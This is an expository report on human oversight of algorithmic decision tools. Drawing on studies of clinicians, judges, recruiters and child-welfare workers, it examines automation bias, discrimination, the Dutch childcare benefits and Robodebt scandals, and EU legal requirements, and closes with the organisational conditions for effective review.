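An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing, even though it should help a reviewer see where the system went wrong. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians saw some patients with no recommendation, some with a right one and some with a wrong one. Five experts had rated the drugs, and each choice earned a score from 0 for a poor drug to 1 for the best.

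The clinicians averaged 0.357 without a recommendation, 0.384 with a right one and 0.299 with a wrong one. Only the decline after wrong recommendations was statistically significant. The clinicians gained little from right recommendations, even though the simulated system would have scored 0.667 alone. They were about as confident in their choices after wrong recommendations as after right ones, so they had little warning of a mistake.

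The average score fell to 0.262 when a wrong recommendation came with the four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. This was the only type of explanation with scores significantly below those for patients without a recommendation. Jacobs and colleagues also tried explanations based on general prescribing rules. The average with these was 0.327, but the two types did not differ significantly. A list of plausible reasons may persuade people without helping them check whether the drug suits the patient.

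Explanations can improve average accuracy without helping people detect errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made participants follow the advice more often, which raised their accuracy because the advice was usually right. Some participants also saw two separate conclusions from the system, one based on the photographs and one on the technical specifications. When the two agreed, participants followed the advice more, although agreement did not make it more likely to be right. When the two conflicted, seeing them had no effect on participants' decisions.

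Language models write fluently and confidently, which could make such persuasion stronger. *Augmentation or erosion* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Across the experiments in the meta-analysis, explanations did not significantly improve or worsen the combined performance of people and AI.

### When reviewers add value

Gaube and colleagues note that whether overseers detect errors depends on how detectable the errors are and how capable the overseers are of identifying them. Results are generally poor, but the exceptions suggest what makes errors easier to catch.

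Reviewers do better when they have relevant information that the system lacks. The Allegheny workers had heard the call and could look up the correct records, so a wrong score often conflicted with what they knew. The best bail judges also seem to have relied on facts the algorithm didn't consider. In a survey, they put far more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources than the other judges did, who gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

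But more information can mislead. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. This did not reduce misconduct among the people they released.

Reviewers catch errors more easily when they can check the output against available evidence and know where to look. They can spot a misread employment date in seconds by checking the CV, but they cannot yet check a prediction that someone will perform badly in two years' time. A false mark on a mammogram is easier to correct than a missing one because the mark shows the reviewer where to look.

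Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief on the draft AI Act, describes an experiment Walter ran with Biermann and Horton that compared explanations with feedback on past decisions. An explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants recognise the bias, but on average their decisions did not improve. Feedback improved both recognition of the bias and decisions, perhaps because it taught participants about their own reliability as well as the algorithm's.

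In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice, so participants had little chance to discover when the system tended to fail.

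In experiments with explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. None of the experiments varied only feedback, so other differences between them may explain the contrast. Berger and colleagues still make a good case that the meta-analysis underestimates what experienced reviewers could achieve.

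Many real overseers get little more feedback than these participants did. A judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. The recruiter may hear how hired applicants turned out, but hears nothing about rejected ones. If the tool ranks a good applicant near the bottom and the recruiter agrees, neither the recruiter nor the employer is likely to discover the mistake.

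## Can human oversight stop a system from discriminating?

Human oversight can reduce discrimination by an AI system, but not reliably. Child-welfare workers and recruiters have narrowed gaps between groups in real decisions, while participants in experiments have followed biased advice or acted on their own preferences. Reviewers who see one case at a time are also unlikely to notice discrimination, because it usually shows only in the results for many people.

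### How discrimination enters a system

Discriminatory programming means design choices, data or rules that make a system treat people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. Neither this definition nor EU equality law requires intent. Discrimination is direct if an employer treats a woman worse because she is a woman. It is indirect if an apparently neutral criterion puts women at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

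The provider of the ranking tool in the hiring example must first choose what the tool will predict. The provider wants to find good employees, but no database records who is good, so it might have the tool predict how long people will stay. If women used to leave sooner because the employer refused part-time work to new parents, the tool will rank women lower for a reason unrelated to how well they work.

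The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, whose faulty scores workers often resisted, has a similar weakness. As Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) explain in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, its first version predicted whether someone would report a child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. It did not predict abuse itself. If neighbours report Black families more readily, the tool treats the neighbours' behaviour as a sign of risk to the child.

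A tool can also learn bias from past decisions. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied a system that recommends candidates to recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The system recommended women less often than men, relative to their numbers on the portal. Kaya and Bogers suspect it learned this from decisions made when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photographs. Jobindex had since hidden both from recruiters, but this could not change what the system had already learned.

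If the provider includes sex among the inputs, the tool can use it directly and may predict more accurately. Removing it only partly helps, because other inputs can act as proxies. Career breaks, part-time work and membership of a women's sports club all reveal something about an applicant's sex. A recruiter who sees that the tool marked someone down for a gap in employment may find this reasonable.

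Finally, someone sets the threshold score for an interview. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but women's scores are on average 0.3 standard deviations lower. If the employer sets the threshold at the men's average, it interviews 50% of men and 38% of women, so a woman's chance is about three-quarters of a man's. If it sets the threshold 1.5 standard deviations above the men's average, it interviews 6.7% of men and 3.6% of women, so a woman's chance is about half of a man's. A more selective employer can therefore produce a more unequal result with the same tool and the same scores.

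### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud or pursued them for repayment, often of sums they could not afford. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* explains the role of a risk model the authority introduced in 2013. The model learned from past applications and gave new ones a risk score. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score.

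The model selected the applications with the highest scores for an official to review by hand, and did not stop anyone's benefits by itself. But the official received no information about why an application had scored high, so they could not tell that nationality had contributed to the score. They could see the parent's file, and under the strict rules of the time, a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a parent the whole year's allowance.

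Even a careful review of each file could not have corrected this kind of discrimination. Suppose 5% of all files contain an error, whatever the parent's nationality, and there are as many Dutch parents as non-Dutch. If the model selects 1,000 non-Dutch files and 200 Dutch ones for review, officials will find 50 errors among the non-Dutch parents and 10 among the Dutch. Each finding is correct, yet the authority penalises non-Dutch parents five times as often. If it then trains the model on these findings, the model will associate being non-Dutch with more errors.

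The model was only one cause of the scandal. The repayment rules were harsh, and officials also discriminated without using the model. When they suspected some Ghanaian applicants of fraud, for instance, they requested data on all applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality in the risk model was unlawful and discriminatory.

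### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The officials in the Netherlands did not know that the model used nationality. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested what happens when reviewers do know. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were asked to choose between applicants for jobs or loans.

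The applicants were real people, though the jobs and loans were artificial. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in the two countries added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan of 100 units, turned it into 300, and decided how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well at the sums and who would repay the most.

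For each task they built a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality, and a "fair" model, which left them out. Both also used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. The generic hiring model was right 91.3% of the time and the fair one 84.5%, with almost identical figures for lending. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

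The researchers randomly assigned 460 of the professionals to decide alone, 474 to get advice from a fair model and 477 to get advice from a generic one. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, with the characteristics the generic models used, and chose one applicant from each pair. Those with advice also saw the model's grade for each applicant overall and for each characteristic it considered. The researchers told them that relying on the generic model, but not the fair one, might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

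The professionals followed both models about equally, and neither very closely. Even when a model gave one applicant a much better grade than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They also rated the two models as about equally fair, despite what the researchers had told them.

Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. The generic model shifted choices towards men and increased the disadvantage for Italians. The conference paper by Gaudeul and colleagues describes the result as discrimination against women. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), which gives the fuller analysis, is less consistent. One passage describes the overall effect as a weaker bias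 in favour of women, with a reversal to bias against women only among male professionals. It is therefore clearer that the generic model shifted choices towards men than that it left professionals as a whole biased against women.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. In their view, the professionals overrode the fair model to choose the kind of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences. The low rate of agreement supports the finding of aversion. The evidence for selective agreement is weaker, because the professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much with either model as without one. This suggests that the advice and the preferences mostly had separate effects. It also counts against the researchers' initial worry that people might use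 an unbiased model to discriminate more precisely.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. An employer may therefore get little of the oversight it expects if it asks recruiters to watch for discrimination but rewards them only for filling posts.

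The experiment has several limits. Adding numbers for five minutes is a poor substitute for a real job, and the professionals could not speak to the applicants or call a referee. Those who decided alone did no better than chance, so the professionals had little relevant expertise to weigh against the advice. The researchers did not test the models on separate data, so the accuracy figures may be too high. The fair model was fair only in that it ignored gender and nationality, and age, education and income can still act as proxies for them. Few real employers warn their staff that a tool may discriminate, and the warning in the experiment might have made the professionals more cautious than usual.

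### When people copy the bias

Participants in an American experiment followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were equally qualified, of whom two were white and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Names and memberships of student or cultural organisations indicated race. Because participants had to pick three people, they could choose equal numbers from the two racial groups only by including the unqualified candidate.

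Without advice, participants screening for well-paid jobs chose a white majority 49% of the time. They did so 90% of the time when a simulated AI system recommended only the white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the others. When the system had a milder bias in favour of white candidates, based on how three real language models had ranked such résumés, the figure was 75%.

Distrust of the advice gave only limited protection. Participants who considered the recommendations poor were still much less likely to choose a white majority for well-paid jobs when the system recommended only non-white candidates. Some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations, similar to those used in workplace bias training, before they screened the résumés. Taking the test first seemed to raise the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by about 13%, but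 none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The four main candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice and had little else to base a choice on. The results therefore apply mainly to choices between similar applicants, which are common in hiring. The participants were also online volunteers making hypothetical decisions, not recruiters, though the researchers allowed about a minute per qualified résumé to match the time pressure of real screening.

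Reviewers can also follow a system more readily when its advice fits a stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence. In experiments in the Netherlands, they asked people to decide about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert.

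Selective adherence can create discrimination even if the advice is unbiased. Suppose a tool wrongly ranks ten men and ten women low. If a recruiter corrects the rankings of six of the men but only three of the women, the recruiter adds a gap that an audit of the tool alone would miss.

When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently been in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, and nobody knows how long such alertness would last.

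### When people narrow the gap

In Allegheny County, Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the tool's scores. Under the tool alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. That gap was also somewhat smaller than before the county introduced the tool.

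Interviews and observation suggested that the workers did this by considering the whole report and adjusting for what they saw as the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for evidence that the parents abused drugs. The worker said that a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with the present. If Black parents have more old criminal records, as is likely where the police arrest Black people more often, discounting such records reduces the racial gap even if the worker never thinks about race.

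A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because more children in one group may really be at risk, and investigating both groups equally often would then leave some of those at risk unprotected. The tool was also better than the workers at predicting the outcomes its designers had chosen. Cheng and colleagues respond that the workers had different goals, so accuracy on those outcomes does not fully measure the quality of their decisions.

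In Albright's study of bail, which Cheng and colleagues discuss, discretion had the opposite effect. Judges departed from an algorithm's recommendations in ways that disadvantaged Black defendants more than the algorithm alone would have, and more than judges had before they used it.

At Jobindex, human review reduced the gender gap but did not close it. Kaya and Bogers examined 58,765 job openings between April 2023 and July 2025. They divided the selection rate for available women by the rate for available men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. The ratio was 0.70 for the system's top recommendations and 0.79 for the candidates recruiters contacted from its list. It was 0.88 for the candidates recruiters then found through their own searches, for a combined ratio of 0.85. When recruiters ignored the list and only searched by hand, the ratio was 0.81.

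Two problems weaken Kaya and Bogers' conclusion that people and the system together are fairer than either alone. Recruiters chose when to consult the list, often according to the industry and how hard the job was to fill, so the jobs where they used it may already have differed from those where they didn't. The ratio also compares the people recruiters contacted with everyone on the portal, not with the people qualified for each job. If more of the vacancies were in construction than in nursing, fair recruiters would still contact more men.

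### Why the results differ

A rough calculation helps explain why the same kind of review can reduce, preserve or increase a gap. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of equally qualified men and 20% of equally qualified women, a gap of 10 percentage points. The recruiter accepts its answer in 60% of cases, without regard to whether it is right, and decides the other 40% independently. If the recruiter's own decisions have a gap of 2 points, the final gap is

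0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points

If the recruiter's own gap is 15 points, the final gap is 12, which is worse than with the tool alone. Reviewers who override at random therefore only replace some of the tool's bias with their own. To remove the gap, they must either be biased in the opposite direction or override the tool in the cases where it has wronged someone.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment favoured women, while the generic model favoured men, so the two biases partly offset each other. Both favoured Germans, so their nationality biases added up. In the American experiment, participants had no clear preference and no useful information beyond the advice, and their choices were close to the system's. The Allegheny workers could choose which scores to override because they knew things about the families that put the scores in context. People showing selective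 adherence also choose which recommendations to override, but they do so to benefit people they already favour.

An employer that chose recruiters whose prejudice offset the tool's might interview equal numbers of men and women, but it would add a second kind of discrimination to the first. A man and a woman could each lose an interview because of their sex.

### What one case cannot show

Suppose the recruiter's 200 rankings on one day cover 100 men and 100 women with equal qualifications, and the tool shortlists 30 of the men and 20 of the women. At the men's rate, it would have shortlisted ten more women. But the tool rejected most applicants of both sexes, 80 women and 70 men, and nothing distinguishes those ten women from the other 70 rejected women. The recruiter could study all 80 women's applications and find a plausible reason for each rejection.

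Counting the results by sex helps, but one day is not enough. The usual test compares the gap with the variation that chance alone would produce:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shortlisting rates for men and women, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of men and women, and *p* is the overall rate, which is 25%. One day's gap of 0.10, divided by a standard error of about 0.061, gives a *z* of 1.6. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Statisticians conventionally look for a *z* of about 2 or more, so the result is inconclusive.

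After ten such days, the recruiter has seen 1,000 men and 1,000 women. If the rates stay the same, the standard error falls to about 0.019 and *z* rises to 5.2. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in four million trials. The evidence is now overwhelming, even though the tool has not become more discriminatory and no single application looks any different.

The calculation assumes that the rankings are independent, but applicants for the same job compete with each other, so an analyst would need to adjust for this. More importantly, it assumes that the men and women are equally qualified. An employer with real data has to compare people with similar relevant qualifications, and decide which qualifications are relevant without including the proxies that caused the problem.

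Statistical certainty also differs from the size of the gap. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's after one day and after ten. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, and two-thirds is below that threshold. Kaya and Bogers caution that this rule of thumb may not suit the EU, where no fixed ratio separates lawful from unlawful selection.

Testing for discrimination takes longer when the group is small. If 2% of applicants belong to a particular minority, the recruiter sees four of them a day and needs 250 working days to reach 1,000. Groups defined by a combination of characteristics are smaller still, and these groups can matter most. Wilson and Caliskan simulated résumé screening in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025) and found significant discrimination by some systems, especially against Black men.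 Separate tests for sex and race could understate this discrimination.

### Testing for patterns under the law

If discrimination shows only across many cases, assigning a competent overseer to each decision cannot achieve the law's aim of preventing it. Someone must also compare results across groups, including the final decisions that people make with the system's help. Testing only the tool would have missed the preference for Germans that persisted when people used the fair model. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, therefore recommends continuous monitoring of AI-assisted outcomes. The next section covers how an organisation can arrange this monitoring.

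The AI Act contains parts of such a system. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The technical documentation must state how accurate the system is for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. But a tool could be equally accurate for men and women and still treat them unequally, if its errors were mostly rejecting suitable women and inviting unsuitable men.

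Someone must therefore choose a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the question of whether the deployer's overseer is bound by the provider's interpretation of fairness. If the provider considers a tool fair because it is equally accurate for both sexes, an overseer who finds that it shortlists men and women at different rates may not know whether to report a fault. But the employer cannot simply adopt the provider's view, because equality law applies to the employer's own decisions.

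Statistics also matter to applicants who go to court. Under EU equality law, if a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. A large, well-documented statistical gap could help establish such facts, but the employer holds the figures and an applicant may be unable to get them. In *Meister* (C-415/10), the EU Court of Justice held in 2012 that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. It added that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could be one factor in establishing the presumption.

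Employers often lack the necessary data too. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in September 2021 to prevent recruiters from taking it into account. To measure the gender gap later, Kaya and Bogers had to infer gender from first names, using about 600,000 records in which people had stated it. The method was highly accurate for the people it classified, but it left 5.5% of people in their test unclassified. An organisation can hide a characteristic from recruiters and still let a separate analyst use it to test for bias, but if the organisation never collects that characteristic, it can only estimate it.

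The law creates a further obstacle to testing for some kinds of discrimination. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations, with limited exceptions, from processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. It does not cover sex or nationality, so an employer can test for gender gaps under the GDPR's ordinary rules but needs a special legal basis to test for ethnic discrimination.

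Article 10(5) of the original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk category. The use must be strictly necessary, which means that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended.

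This allows the employer in the hiring example to test its own use of the tool instead of relying on the provider's figures. But Article 4a does not require the employer to run the test or applicants to reveal their ethnic origin. The applicants who most fear discrimination may be the least willing to reveal it.

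## What does an organisation need for oversight to work?

An organisation needs overseers who can change what a system does, know enough to recognise a problem, can stay focused and want to reduce the risk. It must also give them enough time and test whether they catch errors. Official guidance covers training and tools in some detail, but testing much less.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions for effective oversight, which are causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They reason that a person can reliably avert a risk only if an available action would avert it and the person knows about both the risk and the action, can carry the action out, and wants to act. Each condition is necessary, so an employer cannot make up for a missing override button with better training.

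Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. An overseer who lacks one of them can easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for something they could not have prevented. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one.

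Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" power and knowledge without specifying how much, because overseeing a factory robot requires different powers and knowledge from overseeing a university admissions tool. This is reasonable, but an employer cannot tell from the definition whether its recruiter knows enough, so it has to measure how well the recruiter performs.

### Power to change the outcome

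The kind of power an overseer needs depends on the system. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough for staff to be able to disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an intervention that the workplace ignores by default. Severe time pressure can also create a pseudo-option, for instance if an override is available for only a split second.

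The EDPS gives an example from 2020, when England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades according to each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered most. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Managers can also stop staff from using an override that the software allows. In the Polish job centres where staff changed 0.58% of profiles, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An employer should therefore check what happens after an override as well as whether the software allows one. If managers withdraw most of the interviews that recruiters offer to low-ranked applicants, the recruiters have little power to override the ranking.

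### Access to the relevant information

Overseers need to know only enough about a system to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response. Gaube and colleagues identify three points at which monitoring can fail: the information may be unavailable, or the overseer may not notice it or may misinterpret it. Suppose the ranking tool handles foreign diplomas badly. The provider may never have told the employer, the warning may be on a screen that recruiters rarely open, or a recruiter may read "low confidence" as a judgment on the applicant. The first problem calls for better documentation, the second for a better screen and the third for training.

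Police in the Basque Country used the EPV-R tool to estimate the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner, and judges later received its scores too. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, police and judges reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores, and some followed them without evaluating them critically.

Sometimes the provider itself lacks the information, because it built its tool on another company's language model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on 488 questions that help providers of recruitment tools gather evidence of compliance with the AI Act. One question concerns the information and tools that let recruiters interpret a score. The Act entitles providers only to a high-level description of the model they build on and reserves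 fuller documentation for the authorities. Punzi and colleagues suggest that providers negotiate better access by contract. Otherwise the recruiter may have no reliable way to find out why an applicant scored badly.

The order in which people see information also affects their judgement. A judge who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the facts that fit it, an effect called anchoring. Sterz and colleagues describe two remedies. The software can make people think for a while before they decide, or it can withhold its output until they have reached their own view. Experiments suggest that enforced thinking time partly counters anchoring, but also makes people less willing to accept the system.

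### Control over one's own conduct

Overseers have self-control if they can choose any of the actions open to them and carry it out. Exhaustion, illness or boredom can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. The lapse then results from how the organisation designed the job. A long run without mishaps can also produce "learned carelessness", in which people check less because checking has never seemed to matter.

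Content moderation shows how working conditions can wear overseers down. Large technology companies often hire subcontractors to review posts that an automated system has flagged. The EDPS reports that moderators must judge each item within seconds, and that the material includes graphic violence and child abuse. Many receive no counselling. A moderator may be able to delete posts and know the rules well, yet be too distressed or tired to apply them properly. The EDPS concludes that such conditions undermine moderation, though it gives no error rates.

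Employers can vary the work, limit how long anyone reviews without a break and offer support to those who need it. The EDPS also suggests "awareness checkpoints", which are short questions or simulated anomalies that make the overseer re-engage with the system.

Another option is to add a second reviewer. In a sequential check, the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. In a parallel check, each decides without knowing the other's answer, so neither can influence the other. A parallel check of the recruiter's 200 files would double the staff time, so an employer might reserve it for unusual cases.

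### Intentions that fit the role

An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the system's risks while giving due weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues mention a racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly, but ordinary conflicts of interest are probably more common. In their hiring example, an HR manager must both invite only the best candidates and correct unfairness. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite applicants who look less suitable, the manager has a reason not to correct it.

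Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how an organisation can shape its staff's intentions. It used tax records to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The tax office held annual income figures, but benefits depended on fortnightly income, so the scheme spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits with no income. Their annual income was A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. Averaging would make it look as though they had concealed A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, and the scheme could raise a debt they did not owe.

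Before Robodebt, compliance officers contacted the recipient, examined the file and could demand information from employers, according to the official inquiry's report, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. The EDPS writes that many employees processed debt notices without proper review, partly because policies and performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy.

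Staff and the department gave conflicting accounts of whether compliance officers had quotas. YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* quotes a compliance officer who said they had to finalise three reviews a day and 15 a week. Other staff said that managers "publicly shamed" them for finalising too few debts. The department denied requiring a set number. Three reviews a day would leave more than two hours for each, so lack of time may not have been the main problem. But under a target for finished cases, staff get no credit for keeping a case open while an employer looks for old payslips.

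Pressure also came from higher up. *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (The New Daily, 2022) reports testimony by Karen Harfield, then a general manager in the department, that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions. Bannister writes in *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* that employees who raised concerns heard "over and over" that the system was working as intended. One review officer testified that there was "no rationale" for how the debts arose, because the explanations that used to come with them were missing. Robodebt therefore also failed to meet the condition on information.

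The Robodebt scheme wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the inquiry's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Staff with the time and encouragement to check payslips could have cancelled many of the false debts, although better targets would not have made income averaging lawful.

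An employer can avoid similar incentives by not rewarding recruiters for the number of files they close. Sterz and colleagues draw on job design research, which finds that people are more motivated when their work is varied and visibly important, gives them some autonomy and lets them see how well they are doing. A badly designed job can lead people to stop checking, or to override good outputs just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which is based on workshops about designing oversight interfaces, similarly suggests that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely.

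Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", as summarised by the EDPS, assumes that overseers may be biased or self-interested. It therefore calls for limited terms, shared decisions, narrow mandates, published test results and a right to challenge the overseers in court. The EDPS cautions that the proposal may not work if the organisation's own norms are biased, since a newly appointed overseer would learn the same norms.

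### Who oversees what

The framework that Gaube and colleagues developed after the Dagstuhl seminar separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer consists of the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. In the hiring example, it includes the 200 daily rankings, the tool, the recruiter and the quota. The oversight layer has its own task, staff and organisation, and sometimes its own technology, such as a warning system. Overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risk, decide whether to act, intervene if necessary and watch what happens. Because they monitor the whole task layer, they might respond to a run of errors by cutting the quota instead of changing the software.

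Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three kinds. In real-time oversight, people deal with single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, they review results across many cases and change the system or how people use it. In compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual obligations. These are roles, so one person can hold several. The recruiter both uses the tool and oversees it in real time, the combination Baum and Laux consider hazardous.

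The framework includes a template, which its developers filled in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring system in their example scores recorded video interviews, and its transcripts are worse when the sound is poor and the applicant's first language is not English. A hiring manager checks the transcript quality for each applicant, a technician compares scores across groups, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems amount to unfairness. The exercise revealed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility.

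For the ranking tool, the oversight part of the template could look like this.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | The recruiter | An analyst in the HR department | A compliance officer who does not report to the head of recruitment |
| What they monitor | One application, its rank and any warning that the tool could not read part of it | Interview rates by group, overrides and test results | Complaints, the analyst's reports and the time recruiters spend on reviews |
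| Main risk | The tool has misread or ignored a qualification | The tool ranks everyone with a foreign diploma too low | The employer discriminates or breaches the provider's instructions |
| When they act | Before the applicant receives an answer | Every month and after each software update | Every quarter and after any serious report |
| How they intervene | Set the rank aside and assess the application independently | Pause the tool for some jobs and ask the provider to fix it | Suspend the tool and reopen past rejections |

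The three overseers have to pass information to each other. A recruiter who sees two good applicants with foreign diplomas near the bottom of the list can correct both rankings, but cannot tell whether the similarity is a coincidence. The analyst can compare all such applicants, and the compliance officer can reopen earlier rejections. If the recruiter has nobody to report the problem to, the tool will keep making the same mistake and the recruiter may correct it only some of the time.

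### The time budget

A recruiter who works an eight-hour day, with an hour for breaks and other work, has 420 minutes to review 200 files, or just over two minutes each. A proper review involves reading the application, reaching a view, comparing it with the system's rank and recording a reason. If that takes ten minutes, the recruiter can review 42 files a day. Reviewing all 200 would take 2,000 minutes, so the employer would need five recruiters, each with about 20 minutes left for reporting problems.

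If the employer has only one recruiter, it must choose which 42 files to review. Suppose ten of the 200 rankings are wrong. A random selection of 42 will contain about two of these. A better method would be to review cases where the tool is likely to fail, such as unusual careers or files it could not fully read. If 42 such files contain six of the errors, the recruiter can correct up to three times as many with the same effort.

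But nobody then looks at the other 158 files, which still contain four errors. If the warnings share the tool's weaknesses, they may fail to flag the same group of applicants every time. The EDPS accepts sampling where there are too many decisions to review, but warns that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. It recommends samples that represent different groups, and more frequent checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

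The recruiter could therefore review 32 flagged files a day and ten chosen at random from the rest. After 20 working days, the random sample would contain 200 files. If the decisions in five of these were wrong, the estimated error rate among unflagged files would be 2.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. The employer could use this estimate to decide whether it needs more reviewers. The estimate would not help the applicants whose files nobody opened, and their rejections would still be automated decisions under Article 22.

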